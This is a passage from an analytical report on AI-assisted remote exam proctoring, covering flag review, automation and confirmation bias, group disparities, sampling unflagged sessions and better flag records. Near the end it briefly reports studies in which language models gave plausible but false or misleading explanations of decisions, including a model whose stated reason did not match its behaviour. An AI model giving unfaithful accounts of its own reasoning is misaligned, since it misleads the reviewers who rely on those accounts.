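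Examinees had much less information than the staff who judged them. In July 2020, the State Bar of California's *October 2020 Bar Exam FAQs* (2020) promised two rounds of human review after the AI flagged an event and said that applicants could request a copy of the flagged video in order to respond. According to EFF, the notices that arrived in December contained only a short summary of the alleged violation. Examinees had ten days to answer and did not expect to see the video first. By the end of the month, the State Bar's spokeswoman was describing the video as available to applicants who had already received a sanction, whose violation was "disputable" and who asked for a hearing.

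One typical notice said that the examinee's eyes had been out of the camera's view for a prolonged period during an exam that lasted nine and a half hours over two days. Without a time or a clip, an examinee could hardly say whether she had been rubbing her eyes, reading the bottom of the screen or sitting too close to the camera. She could deny cheating in general terms, but that would not distinguish her from someone who had cheated.

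Some examinees had an explanation that the video might not show. ABA Journal's *Thousands of California bar exam takers have video files flagged for review* reports that Reginald Dulaney's laptop crashed during the first essay and that he spent nearly three hours on two calls for technical help. He then received a notice for using an electronic device. A reviewer watching the recording would see him on the phone but would need the support logs to learn why. Lawyers told the ABA Journal that some clients' notices were undated, which made it hard to know when the ten days began.

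The State Bar initially said it would withhold the scores of applicants who challenged a decision and bar them from the February exam while their challenges were pending. After several law school deans objected, it let them register for February. Possible penalties ranged from a warning to a zero for the whole exam, along with a mark against the applicant's character in the licensing process.

Other states had far fewer cases. New York investigated 13 of its 5,150 remote examinees, or 0.25%, while California sent notices to 4.8%. Californians are unlikely to have cheated 19 times as often. ExamSoft says each jurisdiction sets its own rules and makes the final decision, which plausibly explains most of the gap. A state that treats a glance away from the camera as a violation will find more violations in similar footage than a state that doesn't.

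California's later rules are still severe for some violations. Under the State Bar of California's *2024 Chapter 6 Notice Guidelines Administrative Hearings*, which apply the rules as amended in June 2025, an applicant who leaves the webcam's view outside a scheduled break gets a zero for the session and a referral to the moral character unit. The guidelines class this violation as indisputable, so the applicant cannot get a hearing. They treat disrupted video or audio the same way if the applicant's equipment fell short of the minimum requirements. Face detectors are known to flag people as "missing" wrongly. In principle it is easy to check whether somebody left a chair, but an applicant who is wrongly flagged has no hearing at which to point out the error.

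### A recording that could not settle the case

The accused in California could not see the recording, but seeing it would not have settled much in a 2022 Florida case. Kashmir Hill's *Accused of Cheating by an Algorithm, and a Professor She Had Never Met*, in The New York Times, describes a teenager at a community college whom Honorlock flagged during a biology exam. The footage showed her looking down and away from the screen before she answered questions. Her professor took this as cheating and gave her a zero, but she said she had not cheated.

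Someone at the college interpreted a recording of the student and her screen instead of simply accepting the score, but the webcam could not show what she was looking at. The reviewers at Twente similarly could not see anything below a student's chest, though unlike the college, they had no power to fail anyone.

Watching more of the recording could have helped a little. If the student also looked down during easy questions or while reading the instructions, habit would be a better explanation than hidden notes. If she looked down only before difficult questions, the professor's suspicion would be more reasonable, although difficult questions also need the most thought. Even a patient reviewer might have had to conclude that the recording did not show whether she cheated. Whether she kept her marks would then depend on who had the burden of proof.

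### Cheating in sessions that nobody opens

Both of these cases began with a flag. Any cheating the software missed is in recordings that no one reviews, so a university cannot work out the software's sensitivity from ordinary review.

Suppose 1,000 students take an exam, the software flags 100 of them, and a perfect reviewer confirms that ten cheated. If nobody else cheated, the software flagged every cheater, so its sensitivity is 100%. If 40 of the 900 unflagged students also cheated, its sensitivity is 20%. The reviewer sees the same 100 recordings and finds the same ten cheaters in both cases.

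Reviewing flags more diligently does not catch cheating that the software fails to flag. At Twente, no attempt reached Proctorio's default threshold for high suspicion. A university that required staff to review every high-suspicion session would have had none to review, and it could have reported perfect compliance while missing all six cheaters. Similarly, Iowa could raise its review rate to 100% without learning anything about the students who had no alerts.

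The remedy is to review a random sample of the unflagged recordings. If a reviewer watches 90 of the 900 and finds four cheats, there are probably about 40 in total. Finding none would be reassuring but not conclusive, because even with 28 cheats among the 900, a random sample of 90 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. For a one-hour exam, watching the whole sample would take 90 hours, and the reviewer could well miss cheats who were in it, since the Twente reviewers overlooked five of six.

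In the course described in *Explain Your Code* (2026), an AI system examined students on programs they had submitted, in a room with two cameras. The instructor reviewed a sample of the footage, some live and some the next day, and no software analysed it for suspicious behaviour. Any sitting could be chosen for review. Sampling misses most cheating in any single exam, but students whose cheating a detector would miss are as likely to be reviewed as anyone else. A university could combine the two methods by reviewing the flagged sessions and a small random share of the rest.

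The astronomy team deleted each original recording as soon as it had extracted the suspicious segments, to protect the students' privacy. Without the full recordings, nobody can check what the model overlooked, or show that a student flagged for looking away at minute eight had been looking away throughout the exam.

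## How a flag and a reviewer's own bias affect each other

A flag can change how a reviewer judges a recording, and a reviewer's expectations about a student can change how much they trust the flag. The most direct evidence comes from the Duolingo English Test, an at-home test that people can use to apply to universities and whose proctors review the recordings afterwards. Most other experiments concern courts, child welfare or college admissions, where decision-makers usually have more information than a webcam video provides.

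### Upholding a flag that has nothing behind it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. It can lead a reviewer to uphold a flag that the recording contradicts, or to wrongly pass a session because the software marked nothing in it.

Belzak and colleagues tested how often reviewers uphold a wrong flag by showing fake alerts to Duolingo's proctors. The real alert comes from software that analyses typing rhythm for signs that a person is copying from another source. It flags an estimated 1% of people who are not copying. Duolingo tells proctors to treat the alert as preliminary and to look for independent evidence in the recording. The 170 sessions in each trial had triggered no real alert, and earlier reviewers had found no misconduct in them. Proctors still upheld many of the fake alerts, including half of those in the first trial.

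The trials had no comparison group of proctors who saw the same recordings without an alert, so some of these decisions may reflect strictness rather than trust in the software. But without alerts, proctors would have been very unlikely to report copying in half of the sessions their colleagues had already passed. False alarms outside the trials could be even harder to reject, because they are usually triggered by something odd in the typing.

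Medical experts can make the same mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. Duolingo's result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to its own staff, although judging a skin lesion is very different from judging an exam recording.

### Starting from the score

Anchoring means starting from a number and not moving far enough away from it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, studied how people use risk scores like those American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They recruited 554 members of the public online and gave each the profiles of 25 real defendants. Participants estimated the chance that each defendant, if released, would miss court or be arrested again. About half the participants, chosen at random, also saw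 an algorithm's score.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence by comparing the two sets of participants:

Influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it. The average was 0.61. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 40% and the algorithm put it at 60%, an average influence would move the estimate to about 52%.

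Moving towards the score was often sensible, because the algorithm was more accurate than the participants. Seeing the score cut their false-positive rate from 17.7% to 14.8%, but the algorithm's own rate was 10.1%, so they would have done better to trust it more. However, their ratings of the algorithm's accuracy had no significant relationship to its actual accuracy on their 25 defendants, which means they could not tell when to trust it.

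The figure of 0.61 does not carry over to proctoring, where a reviewer usually makes a yes-or-no decision. People's inability to judge the tool probably does carry over, and it matters more in proctoring. Unlike the output of Green and Chen's algorithm, a Proctorio suspicion level isn't an estimate of a probability, and it depends on the settings. An instructor who sees a high score first may need more persuading to clear a student than one who sees a low score first, even if the recording is the same.

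A score may also change what people care about. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested whether risk scores make people focus on reducing risk at the expense of other goals. Participants who used the scores gave risk a higher priority, according to the news outlet Government Technology. This widened the gap between Black and white defendants, and the participants did not seem to notice that their thinking had shifted. A suspicion score could similarly lead an instructor, without deciding to, to care more about catching cheats and less about sparing honest students.

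### Watching a clip that somebody has called suspicious

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes and to give it too much weight. Duolingo's original guidelines left plenty of room for this bias because they told proctors checking a typing alert to look for irregular typing patterns, unusual body movements and irregular eye movements. Almost any recording contains some of these. *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams* (2024) notes that people look at arbitrary spots while they think. A proctor who has just read that a test taker may be copying could easily mistake such a glance for a look at hidden notes.

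Before the second trial, Duolingo removed typing patterns from the list, added the presence of an external resource, and told proctors not to uphold an alert if they saw nothing suspicious in the video. Removing typing patterns made sense because the alert was already about typing. Proctors rejected more of the fake alerts in the second trial, but the trials were about five months apart and used different sessions, so the new guidelines may not explain the whole improvement.

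Green and Chen cite research showing that people interpret police body-camera footage differently depending on their attitudes towards the police. A label could similarly affect how an instructor interprets exam footage, although people probably feel much more strongly about the police than an instructor does about a coloured bar.

A recommendation can also lower how much evidence people require. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 experiment on ways of presenting AI advice, participants were cautious about saying yes when they saw no recommendation. Recommendations made participants readier to say yes but didn't change their overall performance. Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 sessions and make 30 mistakes. One accuses 10 honest students and misses 20 cheats, while the other accuses 20 honest students and misses 10 cheats. A university that counted only correct decisions would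 rate them equally, though the second reviewer wrongly accuses twice as many students.

It is reasonable to infer that a label such as "suspicious" changes what a reviewer sees in an exam clip, but this is not an established fact, because none of these studies showed reviewers the same clip with and without a label.

### Trusting the flag more against some students

Selective adherence means following a machine's output more readily when it matches one's existing beliefs about a group. In Duolingo's trials, the share of fake alerts that proctors upheld depended heavily on where the test taker came from.

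| Nationality of test taker | Fake alerts upheld, first trial | Fake alerts upheld, second trial |
|---|---|---|
| American, Canadian or French | 32% | 13% |
| Indian | 60% | 42% |
| Chinese | 82% | 29% |

Each figure is based on only 15 to 30 test takers. The difference from the Western group was statistically significant for the Chinese group only in the first trial and for the Indian group only in the second. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the differences were in the same direction in both trials.

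Belzak and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between proctors and test takers may be responsible, since 70% of the proctors were based in the Americas or Europe. Proctors could also misread behaviour without being prejudiced about nationality. For example, test takers who are less used to typing in English might look at the keyboard more often, which a proctor could mistake for copying. This mistake would harm an honest test taker as much as prejudice would.

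Green and Chen found a similar but much smaller effect for race. When the algorithm's score was higher than people's unaided estimate, its influence was 0.68 on estimates for Black defendants and 0.54 on those for white defendants. When the score was lower, its influence was almost the same for both groups. A higher score raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That gap was not statistically significant when the researchers averaged estimates by defendant, but it was when they counted every estimate separately.

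Part of the effect came from participants' strong response to prior convictions, which the algorithm had already taken into account and which were more common among the Black defendants. A reviewer could likewise count a student's restlessness twice, once through a high score for head movement and again by treating her fidgeting as a further reason for suspicion. If restlessness is more common in one group, such as students with ADHD, the reviewer will be harder on that group even without having any opinion about it.

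A reviewer's bias may have little to do with whether a flag comes from a machine or a person. In experiments on predictions about teachers' performance, participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert when other evidence contradicted the prediction. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, but the source of the prediction again made no significant difference. A later repetition with civil servants did not find this effect of minority status. If the original result holds for exams, an instructor who distrusts a group would be too quick to believe either a software flag or a colleague's tip about one of its members.

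### Dismissing flags after too many false alarms

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake through alarm fatigue. After seeing many false alarms, they start to dismiss new flags without looking properly. This habit usually produces the right answer. If an exam has 12 flagged cheats and 98 flagged honest students, a reviewer who dismisses every flag is correct in about 89% of cases but misses all 12 cheats.

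Duolingo's data show little sign of this. Under the original guidelines, its proctors rejected 9% of genuine alerts and 50% of fake ones, so they were not treating all alerts alike. They rejected 13% of genuine alerts under the revised guidelines, but that increase followed a change in instructions rather than a long run of false alarms. Belzak and colleagues could not tell whether the additional rejections cleared honest people or let cheats go.

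Some judges have paid less attention to risk scores over time. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment before deciding pretrial release. The tool recommended release without a financial condition for 90% of defendants. The actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then gradually fell back towards its old level, according to Green and Chen. But judges may have stopped following the scores because they disagreed with the policy behind them, so this is weak evidence of alarm fatigue.

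If software produces many false alarms about one group, reviewers could draw opposite conclusions. An instructor who watches the recordings and keeps finding the student's face in plain view will learn to doubt those flags, while one who only looks at the list of names may conclude that students in this group cheat more.

### When people corrected or ignored the software

In several field studies, professionals did not simply follow the algorithm's recommendations. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on risk scores in criminal courts and finds no evidence that judges rely on them too much. In one randomised trial it describes, with a sample of 1,891, judges who received a tool's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, and their false-positive and false-negative rates did not differ significantly from those in the control group.

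The largest experiment in education also found little effect. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that were about equally accurate at predicting admission but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale of 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random. When the models disagreed, showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

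This is good evidence against a large effect, but a moderate one remains possible. The margin of error allows for an increase of up to about 1.1 points, and only about 4% of these applicants got in. Every officer saw some kind of score, so the experiment could not measure the effect of seeing a score at all.

Child-welfare workers have gone further and corrected wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff who decide which hotline calls to investigate were less likely to follow a risk-scoring tool when the displayed score misstated the risk, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They were also about equally willing to follow it for Black and white children. Lee and colleagues report that call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, narrowed the racial gap in the share of children referred for investigation from the 20% that the algorithm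 alone would have produced to 9%.

But the freedom to override a score can also add bias. In Virginia, judges departed from the algorithm's recommendations in ways that led to longer sentences for Black defendants, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. In Kentucky, judges were more likely to override a recommended default and impose harsher bond conditions on Black defendants than on comparable white defendants.

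Proctoring reviewers may find it harder to correct the software than admissions officers and hotline workers do. An admissions officer can use essays and recommendation letters to form an opinion that doesn't depend on the score, and a hotline worker can use the caller's account. An instructor may have only a clip of a student glancing down. The admissions officer also has to read every application, whereas the instructor may have opened the recording only because of the flag. The encouraging results therefore apply best to flags that a reviewer can check by looking, such as a report that a plainly visible student was missing, and much less to ambiguous glances and noises.

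### How the two biases multiply

Suppose 1,000 honest students in each of two groups take an exam. The software flags 5% of group A and 20% of group B. Reviewers then wrongly uphold 10% of group A's flags and 15% of group B's. These percentages are invented.

| | Group A | Group B | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest students flagged | 50 | 200 | 4 times |
| Share of these flags upheld | 10% | 15% | 1.5 times |
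| Wrongful findings | 5 (0.5%) | 30 (3%) | 6 times |

The gaps multiply because an honest student is found guilty only if the software and the reviewer both make a mistake:

Chance of a wrongful finding = chance of a flag × chance that the reviewer upholds it

A university that checked only its reviewers would see a difference between 10% and 15% and might think it minor. Even if reviewers treated both groups equally and upheld 10% of the flags in each, group B would still have 20 wrongful findings, compared with five in group A. To cancel the software's disparity, reviewers would have to uphold only 2.5% of group B's flags, or five out of 200.

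Reviewers could do this without knowing about the disparity if the software's mistakes were obvious and they opened every recording. Suppose the additional 150 flags in group B all mark a student as missing while her face is clearly visible. A reviewer who opens all 200 recordings can dismiss those 150. If the reviewer upholds 10% of the remaining 50, both groups end up with five wrongful findings. Mistakes this obvious are a realistic possibility, since most of the additional flags on darker-skinned students at Louisville were "Missing from Frame" flags.

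Human review does not even out the results for the two groups when the clips really show what the flags describe. Suppose the extra flags on group B are for head movements, and every clip shows a student moving her head. To produce equal results, the reviewer would have to demand much stronger evidence against students in group B. A reviewer who does not know the error rates has no reason to do this, and it would look like favouritism. Doing so would probably also clear more students in group B who had cheated.

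An instructor is unlikely to discover the disparity alone. In a class with 20 honest students from each group, the software would flag on average one student in group A and four in group B, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A larger class would make the pattern clearer, but the instructor still couldn't rule out that students in group B might cheat more. The legal analysis *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can judge whether decisions are biased without knowing the correct decisions. Green and Chen also asked participants how fair the algorithm was, and the answers had no significant relationship to the difference in its false-positive rates for the Black and white defendants the participants had seen.

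### Are unaided invigilators any fairer?

Bias would remain without the software. An invigilator in an exam hall may watch one student more closely because of her race or a rumour about her, and no log records where the invigilator looked.

*Evaluating Fairness in AI-Assisted Remote Proctoring* (Belzak, Burstein and von Davier, 2025) found that remote proctors were less likely to report rule violations by test takers of a similar nationality to their own than by others. Gender and age did not seem to matter. Decisions based on AI signals appeared less prone to nationality bias than decisions based on human evaluation alone, although the researchers say this needs more study.

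That is the most direct evidence in favour of automated proctoring, but it seems to conflict with Duolingo's study of fake alerts, which proctors upheld far more often against Chinese and Indian test takers. Both results could hold if proctors are even more biased without an alert. Neither study tested this by having proctors judge the same recordings with and without an alert.

Some proctors are consistently lenient and others consistently strict, according to a research abstract quoted in TOEFL Resources' *Educational Measurement on Remote Proctoring*. Duolingo says its proctors agree less about whether somebody looked away too much than about plagiarism. Whether a test taker's score counts can therefore depend on who reviews the recording. Software with fixed settings at least applies the same threshold to everyone.

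Duolingo says that automated tools, retraining and monthly checks have made its proctors more consistent. About 90% of them agreed with its plagiarism detector when it identified plagiarism. But high agreement doesn't show that proctors are accurate, because they could all uphold the same wrong flag. Duolingo's *A test center could never make cheating this difficult* also claims that its process eliminates proctor bias. The company's own research contradicts this, although reviewing recordings afterwards does prevent test takers from pressuring or bribing a proctor.

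A shared score can reduce arbitrary suspicion. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a child-protection field experiment in which seeing a risk score led workers to investigate far fewer Black children with below-median risk, bringing the rate close to that for other children. A low suspicion score could similarly help a student whom an instructor already distrusts. This is safe only if a low score is good evidence of honesty, which it was not at Twente and Louisville.

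A more even-handed score may not lead to more equal results. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) examines a county that replaced a housing assessment criticised as racially biased. The new tool's scores were distributed similarly across racial groups, and staff decisions followed them more closely. But the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities in who received housing services had fallen.

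A uniform rule such as "no face for 20 seconds" is also unfair if the software loses track of darker faces more easily. Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective with Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose limiting the false-alarm rate in each group separately. With a limit of 5% in the example above, group B would have 50 wrong flags instead of 200. If reviewers still upheld 15% of them, there would be seven or eight wrongful findings, compared with five in group A. Group B's total would fall from six times group A's to 1.5 times, with no change in how reviewers work.

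### What comparison would settle the question

Coghlan and colleagues say the claim that digital proctoring is fairer than traditional invigilation needs empirical support. The relevant figures, with and without the software, are the share of honest students in each group who are wrongly found to have cheated and the share of cheats who are caught.

Researchers could measure both in an exam hall where students work on laptops running the proctoring software. Some volunteers would cheat on instruction, and several extra cameras would help establish that the others were honest. Invigilators in the room would report suspected cheating without seeing any flags. Two equal groups of reviewers would then judge the webcam recordings in equal time, one group with flags and one without. Comparing these groups would show what the flags add. Comparing the reviewers who saw flags with the invigilators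 would show which group accuses fewer honest students and which catches more cheats. The hall would not reproduce bad lighting or shared bedrooms, so researchers would also need recordings made in students' homes.

A university could run a simpler test in ordinary courses by adapting Lee and colleagues' method. It would choose two equally defensible settings profiles, calculate both scores for every session, and show the reviewer one at random. If reviewers made more findings when shown the higher score, the university would know that an arbitrary setting was influencing its decisions, but not which findings were correct.

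Researchers would need about 15,600 honest sessions from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between wrongful-finding rates of 0.5% in one group and 0.75% in the other. A large vendor might have that many recordings, but it would still have to establish that the students in them had not cheated.

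## What information and procedures would let a reviewer test a flag

Even without an experiment on thousands of recordings, an instructor could judge a flag better if she knew what the software had measured and watched the recording before seeing the score. Only the vendor can supply the measurements, but a university can change how it reviews recordings without the vendor's help.

### A usable flag record

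Respondus shows the "Missing from Frame" flag without its time limit. The table expands the flag into a record that a reviewer could test. All the values are invented.

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger in words | The software found no face in the picture. It did not check whether the chair was empty. |
| Threshold and measured value | Flags after 20 seconds without a face; this gap lasted 34 seconds |
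| Settings in force | Standard sensitivity, unchanged since the exam; scratch paper allowed |
| Software version | Face detector 5.2, in use since 3 March |
| Recording | Webcam, sound and screen, from a minute before the gap to a minute after it |
| Rest of the exam | 11 shorter gaps, all during calculation questions |
| Picture quality | Dim room, lamp behind the student |
| Known innocent causes | Writing on paper, a cap, a hand on the face, backlighting, a tilted screen |
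| Flags where the student was in view | Good light: 6 in 100 (lighter skin 5, darker skin 8). Dim light: 38 in 100 (lighter skin 30, darker skin 52) |
| Honest students who get this flag | 22% if the exam allows paper, 4% if it does not |

An instructor who saw only the label might start by asking the student where she went. The record shows that the software lost her face whenever she had something to calculate, and that it often loses faces in dim rooms. The clip shows the top of her head and a moving pen, so the instructor closes the flag and has no reason to contact her.

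A record can also strengthen a flag. Suppose the room is bright, the chair is visibly empty for 34 seconds, and the student changes her answer to question 12 nine seconds after sitting back down. The instructor then has a good reason to ask what happened. Respondus already logs when students enter or change answers, so this part of the record would need no new data.

The second-to-last row counts detector errors, while the last row counts honest students flagged for any reason. The figures by skin tone need care because even the Louisville researchers often disagreed about a student's skin tone. An instructor can use the figure for dim light without classifying anyone. The group figures are more useful to the university when it decides whether to use the detector.

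Some products already supply parts of such a record. Duolingo's tool, described in *AI-assisted Gaze Detection for Proctoring Online Exams*, plots the direction of the test taker's gaze in each frame. A proctor who sees a suspicious glance can select that part of the plot, and the software highlights every other moment with a similar gaze. The proctor can then more easily see whether the test taker looks down throughout the exam or only before answering.

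A clear description of a flag is not enough to test it. Examity's *Flag System* explains that a yellow or red flag on a typed signature means the student's typing rhythm "differs slightly" from the one in her profile. A reviewer can understand this but still doesn't know how large the difference was or how often honest students' typing varies that much.

Reporting the threshold, the measured value and the version should cost a vendor little, because the software already needs them to raise the flag. Measuring error rates is expensive, because someone has to collect exam recordings and establish what the students in them were doing.

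### What the reviewer, the student, the buyer and the auditor need

A single document containing everything would overwhelm most readers. A reviewer has to judge one clip, while an auditor has to check whether the vendor's reported error rates are accurate.

| Reader | Information needed | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The flag record and the full recording | Deciding whether the recording gives a reason for suspicion |
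| Accused student | The alleged rule violation, the measured event and the clip, in time to respond | Explaining the event or pointing out an error |
| Institution buying the software | Error rates by group and recording condition, known limits, planned changes | Rejecting the product, switching off a detector or negotiating a limit on errors |
| Outside auditor | Access to run test recordings, exact thresholds, the vendor's test data | Measuring the error rates independently |

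Coghlan and colleagues argue that students need some information before the exam, including how to avoid triggering a flag and how to contest a finding. An accused student also needs to know the basis for the accusation, which California's notices barely explained.

A university can use its bargaining power before it signs a contract. It could, for example, require the vendor to keep false alarms below a limit in every group, as Fauss and Choi propose. It would also need the right to test compliance, or it would have to rely on the vendor's claims.

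### AI Cards and the figure of 98.9%

A buyer needs documentation of the whole system as well as records of single flags. In *AI Cards*, Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues (2024) propose a summary sheet with nine sections, including the system's intended use, components, risks and any planned changes. They designed it around the documentation EU law requires. Their example is Proctify, an invented product that analyses webcam video and raises an alarm when, for instance, a student looks away or a second person appears.

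Golpayegani and colleagues have the fictional vendor of Proctify disclose that the system may be less accurate for students with darker skin, raises more false alarms for students with glasses, and produces both more false alarms and more missed detections when a disability or health condition affects a student's facial behaviour. The vendor also lists the risk that instructors rely too much on the alarms. It gives version numbers for the face-analysis toolkit, the model that judges behaviour and the training dataset, and plans bimonthly changes to the model. A student who appeals in June could therefore ask whether the model that flagged her in March is still in use.

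The documentation also gives the accuracy of Proctify's alarms as a single number, 98.9, which alone doesn't show what the vendor counted. If it counted video frames and the software checks one frame per second, 98.9% accuracy means about 40 mistakes in a one-hour exam. If it counted sessions, there would be 11 mistakes in 1,000 sessions, but these could be missed cheats or false alarms. If 20 of the 1,000 students cheated, the number of wrong alarms could range from none, if all 11 mistakes were missed cheats, to 11 out of 31, if all were false alarms.

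Accuracy could also differ greatly between groups without changing the average. If all 11 mistakes affected a group of 100 students, accuracy would be 89% in that group and 100% for everyone else. An instructor reviewing one alarm therefore learns very little from the 98.9% average. She needs separate miss and false-alarm rates for that kind of alarm in that kind of recording.

In a survey, Golpayegani and colleagues asked 23 students on a data governance course what they thought of the card format. Some asked for details that would help a reviewer test a flag, such as the system's limitations and the dates and results of tests. Most thought the card would be useful for communicating with the public, but four did not.

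### Explanations can raise trust without improving decisions

Giving reviewers better information about a flag does not guarantee better decisions. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. But more trust helps only when the system is right. An explanation that makes reviewers more willing to uphold every flag will also lead to more wrongful accusations.

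*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes research in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence instead of judging their content. In a neuroradiology study it cites, detailed, fluent explanations from GPT-4 led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong. The paper recommends making users check the advice, for instance by asking them why it might be wrong. In proctoring, the review screen could require a reviewer to choose the most plausible innocent cause from those listed in the flag record and say what in the recording rules it out.

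Explanations can also make people trust a system too little. Earlier research summarised in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) found that explanations help people understand how a system works, but that users may underestimate its accuracy if an explanation means little to them. An entry such as "face confidence 0.41" could have this effect on an instructor who doesn't know which values are normal. "No face for 34 seconds" is easier to check against the video.

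### A proctoring system with visible rules

The most relevant evidence from proctoring comes from *A Visual Analytics Approach to Facilitate the Proctoring of Online Exams*, which describes a system that uses simple rules to find four kinds of event: a missing face, an unusual head position, copying or pasting, and leaving the exam page. A head position counts as unusual if it is more than three standard deviations from that student's average. Reviewers can change this threshold and the weight of each kind of event.

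The display starts with a list of students and lets the reviewer open one question, then a timeline, and finally the video. Beside the timeline, it compares the student's head position with her position on other questions and with other students' positions on the same question. A reviewer can therefore see whether a long question made everyone turn their heads.

The researchers give two examples that show why this is useful. In one, the video clearly showed that a student's cluster of unusual head positions came from him taking a drink. His log also showed him leaving the page and copying or pasting, so dismissing the head movements did not clear him. In the other, a student looked at a second computer behind his laptop, and the software marked those moments only after the researchers lowered the threshold from three standard deviations to two.

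Sixteen people with experience as teaching assistants then tested a simplified version. Each judged 20 clips with the system and 20 by watching ordinary exam video, and had ten minutes for each set. Half the clips in each set contained cheating.

| | Ordinary video | Visual system |
|---|---|---|
| Clips judged correctly | 60.6% | 88.8% |
| Honest clips judged as cheating | 31.3% | 1.9% |
| Cheating clips missed | 50.0% | 21.0% |
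| Average time | 464 seconds | 374 seconds |

The improvement is large, especially in false accusations, but the explanations may not have caused it. People using the system also had mouse and page data, which can reveal cheating that a webcam cannot. A fairer test would give a third group the same data and flags without the thresholds or comparisons. The clips also came from a mock exam in which students were told to cheat and mostly used common methods. Half of the clips contained cheating, which would be rare in a real exam.

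Some participants watched every clip to check that the system was reliable, while others skipped clips in which it had marked nothing. Those who skipped clips would miss the student with the second computer unless they had lowered the threshold.

### Summaries written by language models

Some vendors now use AI to describe what happened in an exam. Talview's *Session summary report FAQs* describe a report that summarizes the session in plain language and explains the severity of each incident. Talview calls the summary a starting point for use alongside the video, but also says the report lets proctors decide without watching the full recording. A busy proctor will probably prefer to skip it.

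The report usefully provides separate clips for the camera and the screen, and divides each clip's timeline into ten-second sections that list the events. But its labels are easy to confuse, because "High" means high integrity when applied to a session and serious concern when applied to an incident.

A summary can also sound right but give the wrong reason for a flag. If a rule about missing faces raised the flag, a language model given only the clip may write that the student "appeared to consult notes". A reviewer may then think the software detected notes.

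Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, tested a similar arrangement by having five language models explain unfavourable decisions made by a different, simpler model. They used 100 cases from each of four datasets on credit, employment and education. The language models sometimes made plausible but false statements. Certain characteristics in the data triggered these errors, so some social groups received less accurate explanations than others. When the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex or race, the models also gave some disadvantaged groups less explanation or described them more negatively. Using a more faithful language model removed the differences in accuracy, and withholding those characteristics from the prompt removed most of the other differences. A proctoring vendor could run the same test by changing only the student's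 sex or disability status in the prompt and comparing the summaries.

The situation is different when the model that raised the flag also explains it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. They measured the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removes:

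Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations by a different model helped less, even when that model was stronger. But 5% to 15% of the models' explanations of their own answers were highly misleading, meaning they led every observer, all of them AI models, to the wrong prediction. In one example, GPT-5.2 let four men die in a hypothetical accident, with the explanation that it would avoid active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it swerved.

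A university could test flag records in the same way. It would show instructors a flagged clip and ask them to predict whether the software would also flag a similar clip, first with only the label and then with the record. If their accuracy rose from 60% to 80%, the record would have halved their errors.

A vendor can report a simple trigger with a fixed sentence, such as "The software found no face for 34 seconds," without using a language model. If the vendor wants more natural wording, it can follow *EvalxNLP* (2025), a toolkit for explaining language software, which uses a language model only to put already calculated scores into words. The reviewer can then compare each statement in the summary with an entry in the record.

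### Judging the recording before seeing the score

A university can make its reviewers more independent even if the vendor discloses nothing. It can hide the score, the colour and the flag label until the reviewer has watched the clip and written down a first verdict. If the product can't hide them, a colleague can give the reviewer a list of recordings and timestamps instead.

*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment on AI advice in which participants make a prediction and rate their confidence, see the AI's prediction and explanation, and then decide again. Comparing the two decisions shows how far the advice moved them. A university that recorded reviewers' verdicts before and after they saw the red bar could look for reviewers who often change "nothing suspicious" to "suspicious" but cannot name anything new in the recording.

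An exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that people who are more confident in their first judgment are less likely to switch to an AI's answer. The analysis covers 206 trials, from 27 people, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of switching fell by 42%. Someone with a 50% chance of switching at one confidence level would have about a 37% chance at the next level up.

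But this does not show that answering first makes people more accurate. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right, so confidence may also make people stick with a wrong answer. An instructor who already distrusts a student could record a confident suspicion and then ignore an innocent explanation in the flag record. The university should therefore require the instructor to record what she saw, such as "eyes down for eight seconds, right hand out of view", along with her verdict.

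### Mixing flagged and unflagged recordings

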